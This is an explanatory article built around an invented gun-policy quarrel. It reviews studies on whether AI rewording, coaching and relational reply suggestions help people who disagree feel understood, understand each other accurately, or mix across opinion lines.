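# Can language models help two people in a heated online argument understand each other?

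## What goes wrong in heated online arguments, and how understanding is measured

Language models, which power ChatGPT and other chatbots, are computer programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Researchers have tried using them in disputes to mediate, speak for an absent side, draft joint statements, sort social media posts and help one person write. They hoped each use would help people who disagree understand each other better. Judging whether it did requires knowing what goes wrong between people in an argument, and what researchers measured when they reported more "understanding".

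In an invented example, Ruth and Carl argue under a local news story about a bill that would require background checks for private gun sales. Ruth, who has two children at the town school, supports the bill. She posts that anyone against it cares more about a hobby than about dead children. Carl, who hunts, answers that people like her won't stop until the police have emptied every gun safe in the county. Ruth calls him paranoid, and he calls her a tyrant. But Ruth doesn't want to take guns from lawful owners, and Carl would accept the checks themselves. He objects because the bill lets the state keep the records, which he thinks will become a register of gun owners.

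Each of them holds a misperception, which is an error about what someone else believes, wants or feels. A researcher could measure the error by asking that person.

### How the quarrel goes wrong

Online arguments become heated partly because insults provoke more insults. *Study finds a specific emotional route from feeling humanized to political compromise* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment from February 2021 in which the researchers Melissa Pavetich and Sofia Stathi showed 353 British Conservative and Labour supporters invented social media posts, supposedly by people from the rival party. Some participants read that their own party's supporters were "animals and brutes", and others read that they were "sophisticated". Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups differed at the start only by luck, and a clear difference afterwards must come from the posts.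 On a 7-point scale, the wish to hurt or humiliate opponents averaged 2.55 among the insulted Labour supporters and 2.05 among the praised ones. For Conservatives, the averages were 2.32 and 1.82. No group read neutral posts, so the half-point difference could be harm from the insults, good from the praise, or some of each. Even the insulted readers averaged near the low end of the scale.

Ruth and Carl also each think the other's view is more extreme than it is. In *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*, Oshinski explains how the research organization More in Common measures this error across whole parties. For example, its researchers ask Republicans what percentage of Democrats think law-abiding citizens should have the right to bear firearms, and compare the answer with the percentage of Democrats who say they think so. In a 2022 study, 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility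 to learn from the past, but Democrats guessed that only 35% would.

Neither of them also shows any sign of having understood the other. Carl may well have noticed that Ruth is frightened for her children, but his reply doesn't show it, so to her it looks the same as if he hadn't read her post.

### How far partisans overestimate the other side's hostility

In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Markant, Sah and colleagues asked 483 American partisans in March 2025 to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly a typical member of the other party supports partisan violence. They compared these guesses with each party's own answers from June 2022. Democrats guessed 40.5 points too high and Republicans 24.9. Opinion could have shifted in the three years between, but there is little sign that violence became popular. A survey in the week after the assassination of the activist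 Charlie Kirk found 1% support for partisan murder, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025). In the same survey, 81% of Democrats blamed Republicans for hostile and angry political speech, and 86% of Republicans blamed Democrats.

In other surveys, people estimated what share of the other party holds a given view. The table below draws on Polarization Research Lab's *Misinformation on Support for Political Violence* (2023), The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?*, and *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa*. The Bulwark article cites surveys by More in Common, and its author sits on that group's board. The last source reports two preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick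 out a flattering result afterwards.

| Share of the party that… | Democrats' guess about Republicans | Republicans' own answer | Republicans' guess about Democrats | Democrats' own answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports political violence | 46.2% | 0.7% | 43.1% | 1.8% | Polarization Research Lab |
| supports political violence | 29.6% | 1.8% | 19.5% | 3.5% | *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa* |
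| thinks it important to respect people one disagrees with | 39% | 85% | 36% | 80% | The Bulwark |

The guesses differ considerably between two surveys on nearly the same question, so no single figure deserves much trust, but the direction is the same in every row. The most informative result for online arguments may be from More in Common's *Can Dignity Prevail in America’s Polarized Landscape?*, which reports that only 12% of each party think hostility is justified in conversations with the other side, and that both parties overestimate that share among their opponents.

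People might exaggerate on purpose in such surveys to make the other party look bad. Researchers writing in Scientific American tested for this by asking participants how many of their opponents would approve of basic moral wrongs. Participants guessed about 23%, when the true figure was under 5%, and they still guessed too high when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Careless guessing accounts for some of the gap. When the true figure is 1 or 2%, there is almost no room to guess too low, so careless guesses tend to be too high.

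Results are more mixed when surveys ask about dislike. These surveys usually use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for no feeling either way. A common measure of affective polarization is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, used a survey that asked Americans for these ratings before and after the 2020 presidential election, and also asked them to guess how the other side would rate their party. Most partisans who believed that the other party disliked theirs were right. Before the election, Democrats gave Republicans 19 degrees on average, and Republicans gave Democrats 18. The median respondent overestimated the other side's dislike by only 4 degrees then, and by 7 after the election.

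Beliefs about the other party's contempt were much less accurate. Landry (2021) reports that members of each party rated the other party about 21 points less human than their own on a standard scale, but believed that the other party's members put the difference at about 60.

All of these are guesses about a party, and Carl is only one member. He also argues about politics online, which makes him a poor sample of his party. Oshinski cites New York University researchers who note that the people who post most are often the most extreme. In a 2024 More in Common survey described by The Bulwark, 22% of adults who spent five or more hours a day on social media said that violence is sometimes needed to advance political causes, compared with 6% of those who spent half an hour or less. Ruth's low opinion of an online stranger could therefore be less mistaken than her low opinion of Republicans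 in general.

### Four outcomes that studies run together

Suppose that somebody steps in and the quarrel gets better. Several quite different things may have improved.

*Felt understanding* is a person's report that the other party heard and understood them. If Carl writes that he can see why a parent would lie awake over this, Ruth may feel understood, and say so on a questionnaire, even though Carl still believes she wants his rifles taken away. *Accurate understanding* is a match between what one person thinks the other believes and what the other says they believe. Carl could gain it by reading an old post in which Ruth wrote that hunters should keep their guns, but she won't feel any better understood if he never mentions it.

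*Warmth* towards the other side could rise because Ruth recognizes Carl as the man who towed her car out of a ditch last winter, even though neither has learned anything about the bill. *Agreement* might come from outside the conversation. Ruth could read the bill, decide that its clause on records is a mistake and turn against the bill, while still believing that Carl doesn't care about dead children.

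Improving one outcome can also worsen another. If Carl really did think Ruth's fears were a joke, finding that out would give her a more accurate picture of him but probably make her feel colder toward him.

Experiments show the same separation. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022) tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 American partisans. Twenty-three reduced partisan animosity, which the researchers measured with a feeling thermometer and a decision about sharing money with an opponent. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, so most of the interventions that reduced animosity did not reduce this support. A tool that makes people feel warmer toward their opponents may therefore not change which practices they support.

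The most effective intervention in that study lowered animosity by more than 10 points out of 100, which the researchers also express as an effect size of 0.53. This is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

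The standard deviation here was about 20 points, so a change of 10 points is a *d* of about 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random person from the group with the higher average outscores a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

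Markant and colleagues measured how accurately people understood the other party separately from people's own opinions. Participants guessed how the other party had answered survey questions, and most then saw a chart of the real answers. When asked again later, those who saw the chart put the other side's support for violence 13 points lower than at first, and its support for undemocratic practices 38 points lower. Their own support for such things was only about 1 to 6 points below that of a comparison group that saw no real answers. The drops in their estimates may overstate how much their beliefs changed, because the later question asked them to recall the chart, and people can remember a chart without believing it. Those whose guesses had been least accurate tended to trust the data least.

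### Wording that shows one has listened

Carl doesn't show that he has read Ruth's post. Researchers have studied this kind of failure, and much of their work involves no AI mediator or assistant. The central term is conversational receptiveness, which means wording that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes how researchers worked out which words show this willingness. They collected 2,860 short texts that people had written to an opponent about policing or campus sexual assault, and fitted a statistical model to predict the ratings given by 5,454 people who disagreed with the writers.

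Agreeing with part of the other view ("you are right") and acknowledging it ("I understand that…") raised the receptiveness score most per use. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "sometimes" raised it a little. Negations like "don't" and "can't" lowered it, as did belittling words like "just" and "only". People don't judge receptiveness very consistently. When choosing the more receptive of two texts, an individual rater agreed with the other raters 61% of the time, and the model did no better.

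A receptive Carl might write, without giving up anything he believes, that he understands she is scared for her kids, that she is right that private sales are a gap, and that he thinks the records could end up as a list of owners.

In the discussion forums of two online courses, the researchers found that more receptive posts tended to draw more receptive comments, even between students who disagreed. Those students chose which posts to answer, however. The researchers also studied senior officials from US state and local government and nonprofit organizations, who did not choose their partners. They formed 119 pairs who disagreed about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality, and each pair exchanged five rounds of typed messages. The partners' opening statements were unrelated in tone, but the partners grew more alike over the later rounds, and about 88% of the change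 came from the less receptive partner becoming more receptive.

The researchers then tested cause and effect in a preregistered experiment, in which 729 liberals and conservatives replied to a political statement from the other side. Before replying, a random half read a short lesson on receptive phrases, with a chance of a $50 bonus for using them well, while the rest read about a new species of fish. Then 2,328 people who opposed the writers' politics, and knew nothing of the lesson, each read one reply and answered it. The lesson greatly changed the writers' own wording (*d* = 1.44). It also made their opponents' answers more receptive (*d* = 0.31, or about 59 times in 100 by the conversion above). More than a third of the effect on opponents came from features other than the ones the writer had used, such as answering a hedge with agreement, so the opponents were not just copying phrases.

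They also thought better of the writer, whose ratings as trustworthy, reasonable, likeable and worth talking to again averaged 3.07 out of 5 after a trained reply and 2.52 after an untrained one. Ratings of the writer's whole political side barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.25.

These results are about tone and warmth. The researchers did not ask the opponents what they thought the writer believed, or measure whether anybody changed their mind, so we don't know whether the opponents understood the writer accurately or came to agree. The participants were strangers who wrote one message each, in response to a stranger's case for a set of policies. Nobody had insulted them, so it is harder to say whether a well-placed "I see your point" still works once an argument has reached insults. And since people could produce these phrases after a few minutes' instruction, the phrases are weak evidence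 that the person using them has understood anything, which matters more once a machine can supply them.

### Where a model can act

A model could enter Ruth and Carl's quarrel at five points.

- Before a message is sent. An assistant, meaning a model that helps one person write and is not itself a party to the conversation, could offer Carl a calmer version of his post, as in an experiment with chats about gun policy. The risk is that it tones down his opinion along with his temper. If a model that has instructions to preserve people's opinions keeps shifting them the same way, that is directional bias.
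- During the dispute. A mediator addresses both people and tries to help them settle or understand their dispute. It might begin with a fair restatement of Ruth's position, a summary that she accepts as her own and that adds no slant. In a group discussion the comparable role is that of a facilitator, who guides the talk without taking part in the decision.
- Apart from the dispute, with one party. Ruth could ask a chatbot why a hunter would worry about records. The answer is only as good as the chatbot's picture of hunters, and in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) chatbots playing a party's supporters held more extreme views than the real ones.
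- In drafting a shared text. A model could collect what Ruth, Carl and their neighbours think of the bill and propose a statement that most of them would sign. Here steering becomes a concern: the tool may move people's opinions or decisions in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it.
- In choosing what people see. With bridging-based ranking, a platform puts posts higher when people who usually disagree both receive them well, or when the posts have qualities that its designers expect to have that effect. Ruth might then have come across a hunter's explanation of the records problem before she ever saw Carl's remark about gun safes.

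## Rewording a message before it is sent: the gun-policy chat experiment

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of rewording, which took place in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 1,574 Americans to chat about gun laws with someone who disagreed with them. Some participants had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to help them reword their messages before sending them. Their partners felt slightly better understood. The researchers did not measure whether participants actually understood each other better.

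### How the chats worked

Participants first said whether gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, so Ruth could have met someone like Carl, or someone who simply thought the present law would do. They then chose at random which pairs would get the assistant. In those pairs only one person had it, and that person saw a short tutorial first. The chat went like this:

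1. The assisted person wrote a message. If it was longer than four words, the program held it back.
2. GPT-3 wrote three alternatives, which appeared in random order. One restated the other person's view, one validated it and one was more polite.
3. The writer sent one of the alternatives, edited a version, or sent the original unchanged.
4. The program stepped in again at every other turn, however friendly or rude the message was. The chat was due to end after the fourth time.

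Restatement means repeating the other person's main point back to them. Validation means granting that people may legitimately hold the other view, without agreeing with it. Politeness means saying the same thing with better manners. Suppose that Ruth has the assistant and types "You're paranoid, nobody wants your guns." The three alternatives might look like this (the wording is invented):

- Restatement: "It sounds as though you see this bill as a first step towards taking guns from people who own them legally. I don't think anybody wants to do that."
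- Validation: "I can see that this matters a lot to you, and it's fair to worry about it. I just don't think anybody wants your guns."
- Politeness: "I think that worry may be misplaced, because nobody wants to take your guns."

The polite version is still Ruth's own message, but the other two add something she didn't write: that she understands what Carl is worried about. The researchers' own example, in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*, adds even more. A supporter of gun control types "You are incredibly naive", and one of the suggested replacements begins "I understand that you value guns", though the insult showed no sign of that understanding.

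### What changed

Argyle and colleagues report that GPT-3 suggested 2,742 rephrasings and that writers accepted 1,798, about two-thirds. BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds* wrongly reported that participants accepted all 2,742. The researchers' own totals also look too high. About 520 people had the assistant, so 2,742 prompts would mean more than five each, but the chats were due to end after four prompts. When the researchers compared messages before and after rewording, they used "all 899 original messages replaced by a rephrasing", which is exactly half of 1,798. They may have counted each rephrasing twice, once for each person in the chat. If so, the two-thirds share would still hold, but the average assisted writer would have sent fewer than two reworded messages.

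After the chat, both people answered five questions about the quality of the conversation, including whether they "felt heard and understood by my partner". These questions mostly measure felt understanding, but also respect. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same right to state and argue for their views that one wants for oneself. One was whether participants respect the opinions of people who disagree with them about guns. Someone can score high on reciprocity without liking their opponents or agreeing with them.

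The table shows the differences from chats in which nobody had the assistant, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Partner of the assisted writer | Assisted writer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | about 4 points higher | no clear gain |
| Democratic reciprocity | about 2.5 points higher, and about 6 in full-length chats | higher, by nearly as much as for partners |
| Views on gun policy | no extra change | no extra change |
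| Nearly three months later | no sign of a lasting effect | no sign of a lasting effect |

Ethan Busby, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that a gain of 4 points is comparable to what other conversation experiments find. The partner probably gained more because all three techniques aim to make the reader feel respected, while the assisted writer read messages that had not been reworded. The writers still became more willing to hear opponents out, perhaps because they sent kinder messages or because they got kinder replies. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show which technique helped most, because writers chose which one to use.

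Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, and no more in those with the assistant than in those without it. To test whether rewording changed the subject, the researchers had a program sort messages into topics such as school safety and self-defence, and the mix was about the same before and after. But a reworded message can stay on the topic of background checks while making a weaker case for them, so this test cannot rule out a slant in the rewriting.

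The conversations were fairly pleasant even without help. In every group, the average rating for conversation quality was around three-quarters of the maximum or higher. Ruth and Carl would probably have rated theirs much lower. Christopher Bail, another of the researchers, told Duke Today that the team had not designed the tool to rescue people who were already arguing. More hopefully, the effects seemed largest in chats between people who had disagreed most about gun policy at the start. But the researchers regard that result as weaker evidence of cause and effect, and two people can disagree strongly without being angry.

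### People who left early

Only 698 people, or 44%, were in chats that ran to the planned length. In the other chats, somebody left early. The researchers therefore reported results for five overlapping groups: everybody, and people whose chats lasted long enough for at least one, two, three or four prompts. For chats without the assistant, they worked out how many prompts there would have been, so that they could compare chats of equal length.

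Random assignment makes the comparison fair only when it includes everybody. Selecting chats by length could bias the result, because the assistant could have affected how long people stayed. If its suggestions calmed some angry people who would otherwise have left, the long assisted chats would contain more angry people than the long ordinary chats, and the assistant would look less useful than it was. It would look more useful than it was if its interruptions drove impatient people away. The comparison therefore assumes that the assistant did not affect who stayed, which Argyle and colleagues acknowledge and support with several tests.

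The group sizes in their main figure allow a simple check of how many people were still there at each stage.

| Chat lasted long enough for | Chats without the assistant | Chats with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| one prompt | 90% | 86% |
| two prompts | 62% | 66% |
| three prompts | 53% | 53% |
| four prompts | 44% | 45% |

The shares are almost equal by the end, which is reassuring, but assisted chats lost slightly more people at the start and fewer between the first and second prompts. The kinds of people who stayed may still differ between assisted and unassisted chats.

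*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a related difficulty with experiments on conversations. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that always opens in the same way, but people respond differently, so two people in the same experimental group can soon be having quite different conversations. In the gun chats, too, each suggestion depended on what the two people had written so far.

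The rise in reciprocity from 2.5 points to 6 is weak evidence that more suggestions work better. How many suggestions people got depended on how long they stayed in the chat, and those who stay to the end of a chat with an opponent may respond more to kind wording. Nautilus reported that the assisted group "was divided into four subgroups" that got more or less help, which would have been a good test if the researchers had divided people at random. David Wingate, one of the researchers, told BYU News that people were more likely to feel heard the more often the rephrasings were used. But the published results group writers by how many suggestions they saw, including those they turned down.

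The safest comparison covers everyone assigned, including people whose chats ended before the first suggestion. Partners' higher ratings of the conversation appear to hold for this whole group. The researchers claim a clear gain in reciprocity only for the roughly 86% of partners whose chats reached a first suggestion. If the assistant made no difference in the other chats, gains of 4 and 2.5 points would shrink to about 3.4 and 2.1 across all partners.

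### Whether feeling understood was understanding

Suppose Ruth sends the restatement, and Carl feels that she has finally listened. She may have reread his post and decided that the summary was right, or she may have clicked on it just because it was offered.

Even if Ruth meant every word, she could still be wrong about Carl. His post never mentioned the records, so a model that restates it can only repeat his fear of confiscation. He would feel heard, but Ruth would still not know that he accepts background checks.

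Argyle and colleagues respond to the worry that people were sending words that weren't their own by pointing out that writers could always keep their own text, edit a suggestion or send it unchanged. They also compare the assistant to a trained human moderator. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a machine took over the conversation. Writers turned down about a third of the suggestions, so many of them must have been reading what they sent, but their choices don't show that they had understood their partners.

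The experiment showed that partners felt more understood, but its questions about conversation quality and reciprocity didn't test whether writers accurately understood their partners' views. The researchers could have tested this by asking each writer to describe the partner's view and letting the partner check the description. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nonetheless cites the experiment as showing that the rephrasings improved "mutual understanding".

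*ASIDE* (2026) describes a tool with a check of this kind. Pairs of people went back over a conflict of their own, and a model drafted guesses about what lay behind each person's words. Participants judged the guesses about themselves. They accepted 92 of the 142 guesses, changed 42 and rejected 8, so a little over a third needed correction. The most common discovery people made while editing was a gap between what they had said during the conflict and what they had felt. One participant, who had threatened to run away from home, rewrote angry statements as requests for reassurance. A model given only the angry message can easily miss that wish for reassurance. However, the pairs did this after the conflict, when they had time to think.

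### Later experiments with other writing tools

No one seems to have published a repeat of the gun-policy experiment with a newer model. Later studies have changed the tool, the setting or both. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, which would probably write more natural suggestions, but that would not solve the problem of what the experiment measured.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested whether the wording of a political argument affects the replies it gets. They used a language model to write arguments that varied in tone, in how well they gave reasons and in how willing they sounded to compromise. People in the United States and Britain then replied in their own words. Together, improvements in all three made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made readers more open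 to other viewpoints, but didn't change their political attitudes. The gun experiment likewise improved the exchange without changing opinions. But the 2025 participants were answering prepared texts, not arguing with a live opponent. The Decoder also reports only a slight fall in polarization, when the argument came from someone in the reader's own party, so the study gives little reason to expect that Ruth would think better of Carl.

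Help with writing can also make a conversation worse. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help. The others had one of four tools: a chatbot to consult, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. All four tools made comments longer, and with the chatbot the average comment grew from 19 words to 29. But none improved readers' overall opinion of the discussion, and all four led to more "dislike" reactions. People with the chatbot or the conversation starters found other participants' comments less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did.

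Of these tools, feedback on drafts is most like the gun assistant. People often ignored it when little was at stake. In the discussion of cats, they sent 42% of the comments unchanged after getting feedback. On universal basic income, they used it most often to improve their arguments, which may help someone win a debate but doesn't show the other person that they were heard. The disappointing results don't contradict the gun experiment, because the tools were meant to help people take part and write better comments, and none was built around restatement or validation. The results suggest that an assistant's instructions matter a great deal, and that general help with writing shouldn't be expected to calm a dispute.

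### Couples in real arguments

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real quarrels. Its chat program for couples uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to detect verbal aggression, which the researchers define as personal judgments, labelling, commands or accusations. When the program finds some, it holds the message back before the partner can see it. The gun-policy assistant, by contrast, interrupted polite and rude messages alike.

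The researchers compared an ordinary chat with three modified versions. The first added only a warning, "Verbal aggression detected". The second also suggested wording in a neutral tone. It drew on Nonviolent Communication, a method in which people describe what happened, how they feel, what they need and what they would like the other person to do. The third offered similar advice in a warmer tone and gave a thumbs-up and points to people who revised a message. In the second and third versions, people could also ask for an analysis of what each partner seemed to feel and need.

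Thirty-one people each tried all four conditions while discussing a real disagreement with their partner for up to 16 minutes. They then rated changes in how they communicated, on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating was 5.0 after an ordinary chat, 5.3 with the bare warning, and 5.7 with either kind of suggested wording. Only the two kinds of suggested wording did clearly better than no help, so for these couples, at least, a pause alone wasn't enough. The gun experiment couldn't separate the two effects because its assisted writers got a pause and new wording together.

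Only the warm version clearly raised participants' ratings of their own self-reflection and empathy. The participants were young couples who wanted to improve their relationships, and they could see which version they were using. Nobody tested whether they had understood their partners correctly.

Seven couples then used the program during real conflicts over four weeks. That is too few for useful statistics, but in interviews several people said the warm version's longer text was easy to ignore in an intense argument, and one found the neutral version's short advice easier to take in. Some also doubted that people in the middle of a fight would switch to a separate app. Couples could leave out any conflict they considered too private, so the study may have missed the worst arguments.

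Chan and colleagues left out a button that would replace a message with the suggested one, because they wanted the effort and the words to be the sender's own. People could skip the advice, but to use it they had to revise the message themselves. Participants generally borrowed the idea of a suggestion and wrote their own version. A partner probably has better reason to believe a message revised this way than one replaced with a click, though revising it is also harder for someone who is angry. One participant worried that very detailed help could still make people "lose our own words".

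### Coaching people before the argument

An assistant could also teach people to write better messages and then stop intervening. The short lesson in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* did this without a model and changed both the writers' wording and their opponents' replies. AI coaches can add practice and personal feedback.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to support a language model that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. A brief session of AI feedback improved their messages on six measures that the researchers had chosen in advance. They got better at acknowledging feelings, for instance, and gave less unwanted advice. Independent raters also saw the changed behaviour as more empathic. The researchers found a mismatch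 between the empathy people felt and the empathy their messages expressed. A coach may therefore improve someone's messages without making them care more, and someone who already cares a great deal may still need help showing it. However, it is easier to comfort someone who has lost a job than to acknowledge the views of someone who has just called you a tyrant.

Other tools let people practise disagreeing. *ConflictLens* (2025) describes a program in which people replay a simulated conflict with a romantic partner, label the harmful behaviour, and retry from an earlier point with suggested rewordings. OpenAI's *AI as a conversation partner and coach* presents DebateMate, a chatbot that practises disagreeing with the user and then gives feedback on the user's receptiveness.

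*Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (Carlson, 2026) reviews research on such tools for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, a nonprofit that develops dialogue training. Carlson considers coaching the safest use of AI in this area because a bad session affects only one person, in private. But practice alone may not be enough. In a negotiation-training study Carlson cites, people who negotiated against an AI improved only if they got specific feedback between rounds. Coaching can also make people more confident without making them more skilled, and an AI coach that applies narrow standards of politeness may mark down people from cultures that express respect differently. Most studies measure improvement during or soon after the exercises, so little is known about whether it carries over to conversations with real people.

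Members of the gun-experiment team at Brigham Young University (BYU) have also worked on coaching. BYU's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes a project in which one AI agent coaches people through political disagreement and they then practise with another in a potentially heated discussion. The university reports that guided practice can build confidence and reduce conflict, but gives no figures. The second agent is also used to test what people have learned, and those who do well with it may still lose their temper with a real person.

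## Suggested replies that take the other person's view into account

The gun-policy assistant reworded messages that people had already written. A model can also write the next message itself, and the result then depends on what information it has about the people who will read it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) compared suggestions that pressed the sender's own view with suggestions that also took into account the views of everyone else in the chat. With the second kind, participants ended up among people with a wider mix of opinions, although very few participants changed their minds.

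### Two kinds of help

In July and August 2025, 557 Americans took part in 60 online sessions of about nine people each. They first rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed with statements on seven subjects, such as immigration and gun control. For each session, the researchers picked the subject that split the participants most evenly. The participants went into chat rooms of three or four people and talked for three minutes. Then they could stay, move to another room or open a new one. They did this four times.

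The researchers preregistered the experiment and assigned whole sessions at random to one of three conditions:

- No help.
- Individual help. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that fitted the participant's own survey answer. Its instructions were to reinforce that opinion "even if it is divisive", and to be firm instead of seeking compromise.
- Relational help. GPT-4o also had the survey answers of everyone else in the room. Its instructions were to keep to the participant's view while acknowledging other people's points, finding common ground or sounding cooperative.

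A new suggestion appeared each time someone posted in the room, and people could send it, edit it or ignore it. One individual suggestion for someone who opposed stricter immigration rules included a complaint about "fear-driven narratives". A relational suggestion for the same opinion included an acknowledgment that children's safety was important and the statement that "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too".

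The two versions differ in both information and manner, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the others' opinions helped or a friendly tone would have been enough. Huq and colleagues say that individual help resembles how many AI tools adapt to their users. But a tool instructed to be firm even when that divides people is an extreme case, and we can learn little from its results about ordinary help with writing.

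### Measuring whether people cluster by opinion

The main outcome was stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a room. It is high when people mostly talk to those who agree with them.

Suppose Ruth and three neighbours support the background-check bill, Carl and three others oppose it, and they are split into two rooms of four. Each room contains six pairs, so there are 12 pairs in total. Because the two sides are equal in size and so are the rooms, assortativity here is the share of pairs who agree minus the share who disagree.

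| Who is in the rooms | Pairs who agree | Pairs who disagree | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supporters in one, four opponents in the other | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Three supporters and Carl in one, three opponents and Ruth in the other | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two supporters and two opponents in each | 4 | 8 | −0.33 |

The researchers used the full ratings from −3 to +3, so a pair with strongly opposed views counted for more than a pair who mildly disagreed.

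### Who ended up talking to whom

With relational help, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session. In the simple example, that would mean about 7 in every 100 pairs changing from people who agree to people who disagree. Without help, assortativity stayed level or rose slightly. The difference between the two trends was statistically clear (*p* = .004, meaning that if relational help did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000), but its size is much less certain. Relational help lowered assortativity by 0.056 per round compared with no help, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.095. The interval is wide partly because there were only 20 sessions in each condition.

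Individual help made no significant difference to assortativity, but it made the distance in opinion between rooms grow faster, by about 0.29 points per round compared with 0.11 without help. Because these results are somewhat inconsistent and the distance between rooms was a secondary measure, the evidence that individual help drove people apart is weaker than the evidence that relational help mixed them.

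Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated opinion, so changes of mind can't explain much of the mixing. Relational help didn't make people more likely to stay in their rooms either, since about a third of participants changed rooms after each round, a similar share in all three conditions. The conditions differed in which rooms people moved to, and therefore in whom they ended up with.

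The researchers think friendlier conversation made the difference. They scored the tone of messages from −1 to 1 with a program that counts positive and negative words. Compared with messages written without help, messages averaged 0.136 higher with relational help and 0.048 higher with individual help. Some of this increase was inevitable, because GPT-4o had instructions to sound cooperative. But the messages people wrote themselves in the relational sessions were also more positive, by 0.047. Without help, people wrote less warmly the further their opinions were from those of others in the room, and relational help almost removed that pattern.

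The link between tone and mixing is less certain because the researchers didn't assign tone at random. Based on their published coefficients, a warmer tone predicted more mixing only in rooms that exchanged more than about 30 messages in a three-minute round, which is more than a typical group sent. In quieter rooms, it predicted less mixing.

People could follow the relational advice without a model. In May 2026, the researchers ran another 20 sessions, in which 154 people saw a permanent on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Their messages became slightly more positive (by 0.036), but the participants clustered by opinion as much as people without help. These sessions took place months after the others, so the comparison isn't randomized. A reminder is also a weak form of teaching. The short lesson on receptive phrases changed people's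 wording a great deal, but those people had a chance of a $50 bonus and weren't in a three-minute group chat.

### From a room to two people

Ruth and Carl have no other rooms to choose from, so if neither changes their mind, the distance between their opinions stays the same whatever an assistant does. The closest equivalent to the group result would be that they keep talking when one of them would otherwise have left, but Huq and colleagues didn't test that.

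But two of the researchers had already studied pairs. In *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), 482 people chatted with a partner who shared or opposed their views. They then played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate (Shirado, 2025, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*). Both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still by not cooperating when their partner does. The game therefore tests whether people trust each other when doing so could leave them worse off.

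Suggestions based only on the sender's own views widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded and opposing pairs. Suggestions that took the other person's views into account raised cooperation in opposing pairs to the level of like-minded pairs. This is better evidence for Ruth and Carl's case than the group study, because the partners could not switch to someone more agreeable.

This is still evidence about trust rather than accurate understanding. According to Shirado, the researchers told GPT-4 whether the partners were on the same side or on opposite sides. Knowing that doesn't require understanding the partner's reasons. Shirado says relational help "doesn't change what you say, but how you say it", which suggests that the effect came mostly from tone.

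The model in the group experiment had more information, but still not very much. On guns, the survey asked people whether they agreed that "My Second Amendment right to bear arms should be protected". Carl would agree strongly, but his answer would give the model no information about his willingness to accept background checks or his worry about the records. Ruth might well agree too. A suggestion based on their two answers could be friendly to Carl and still miss his point. Only one of the 20 relational sessions was about guns.

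Neither of these experiments involved people who had already insulted each other. The group discussions were between anonymous, paid strangers and lasted 12 minutes in all. The researchers warn that keeping people in contact isn't always good, for example when one of them is harassing the other.

### Whose words they were

GPT-4o wrote 45.1% of the messages in the sessions with individual help and 37.0% in those with relational help. When people used a suggestion, they sent it unedited 96.3% of the time. People with help sent more messages in total than people without it, but wrote about a quarter fewer themselves.

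In the gun-policy experiment, senders typed a message before the model offered an alternative. Here a person could take part without writing anything, with their opinion taken from a survey answer they gave before the discussion. Use of the suggestions was very uneven. About 18% of people with individual help and 26% of those with relational help never sent one, while the people who relied on suggestions most also tended to post most. One or two people who often clicked on suggestions could therefore set the tone of a room.

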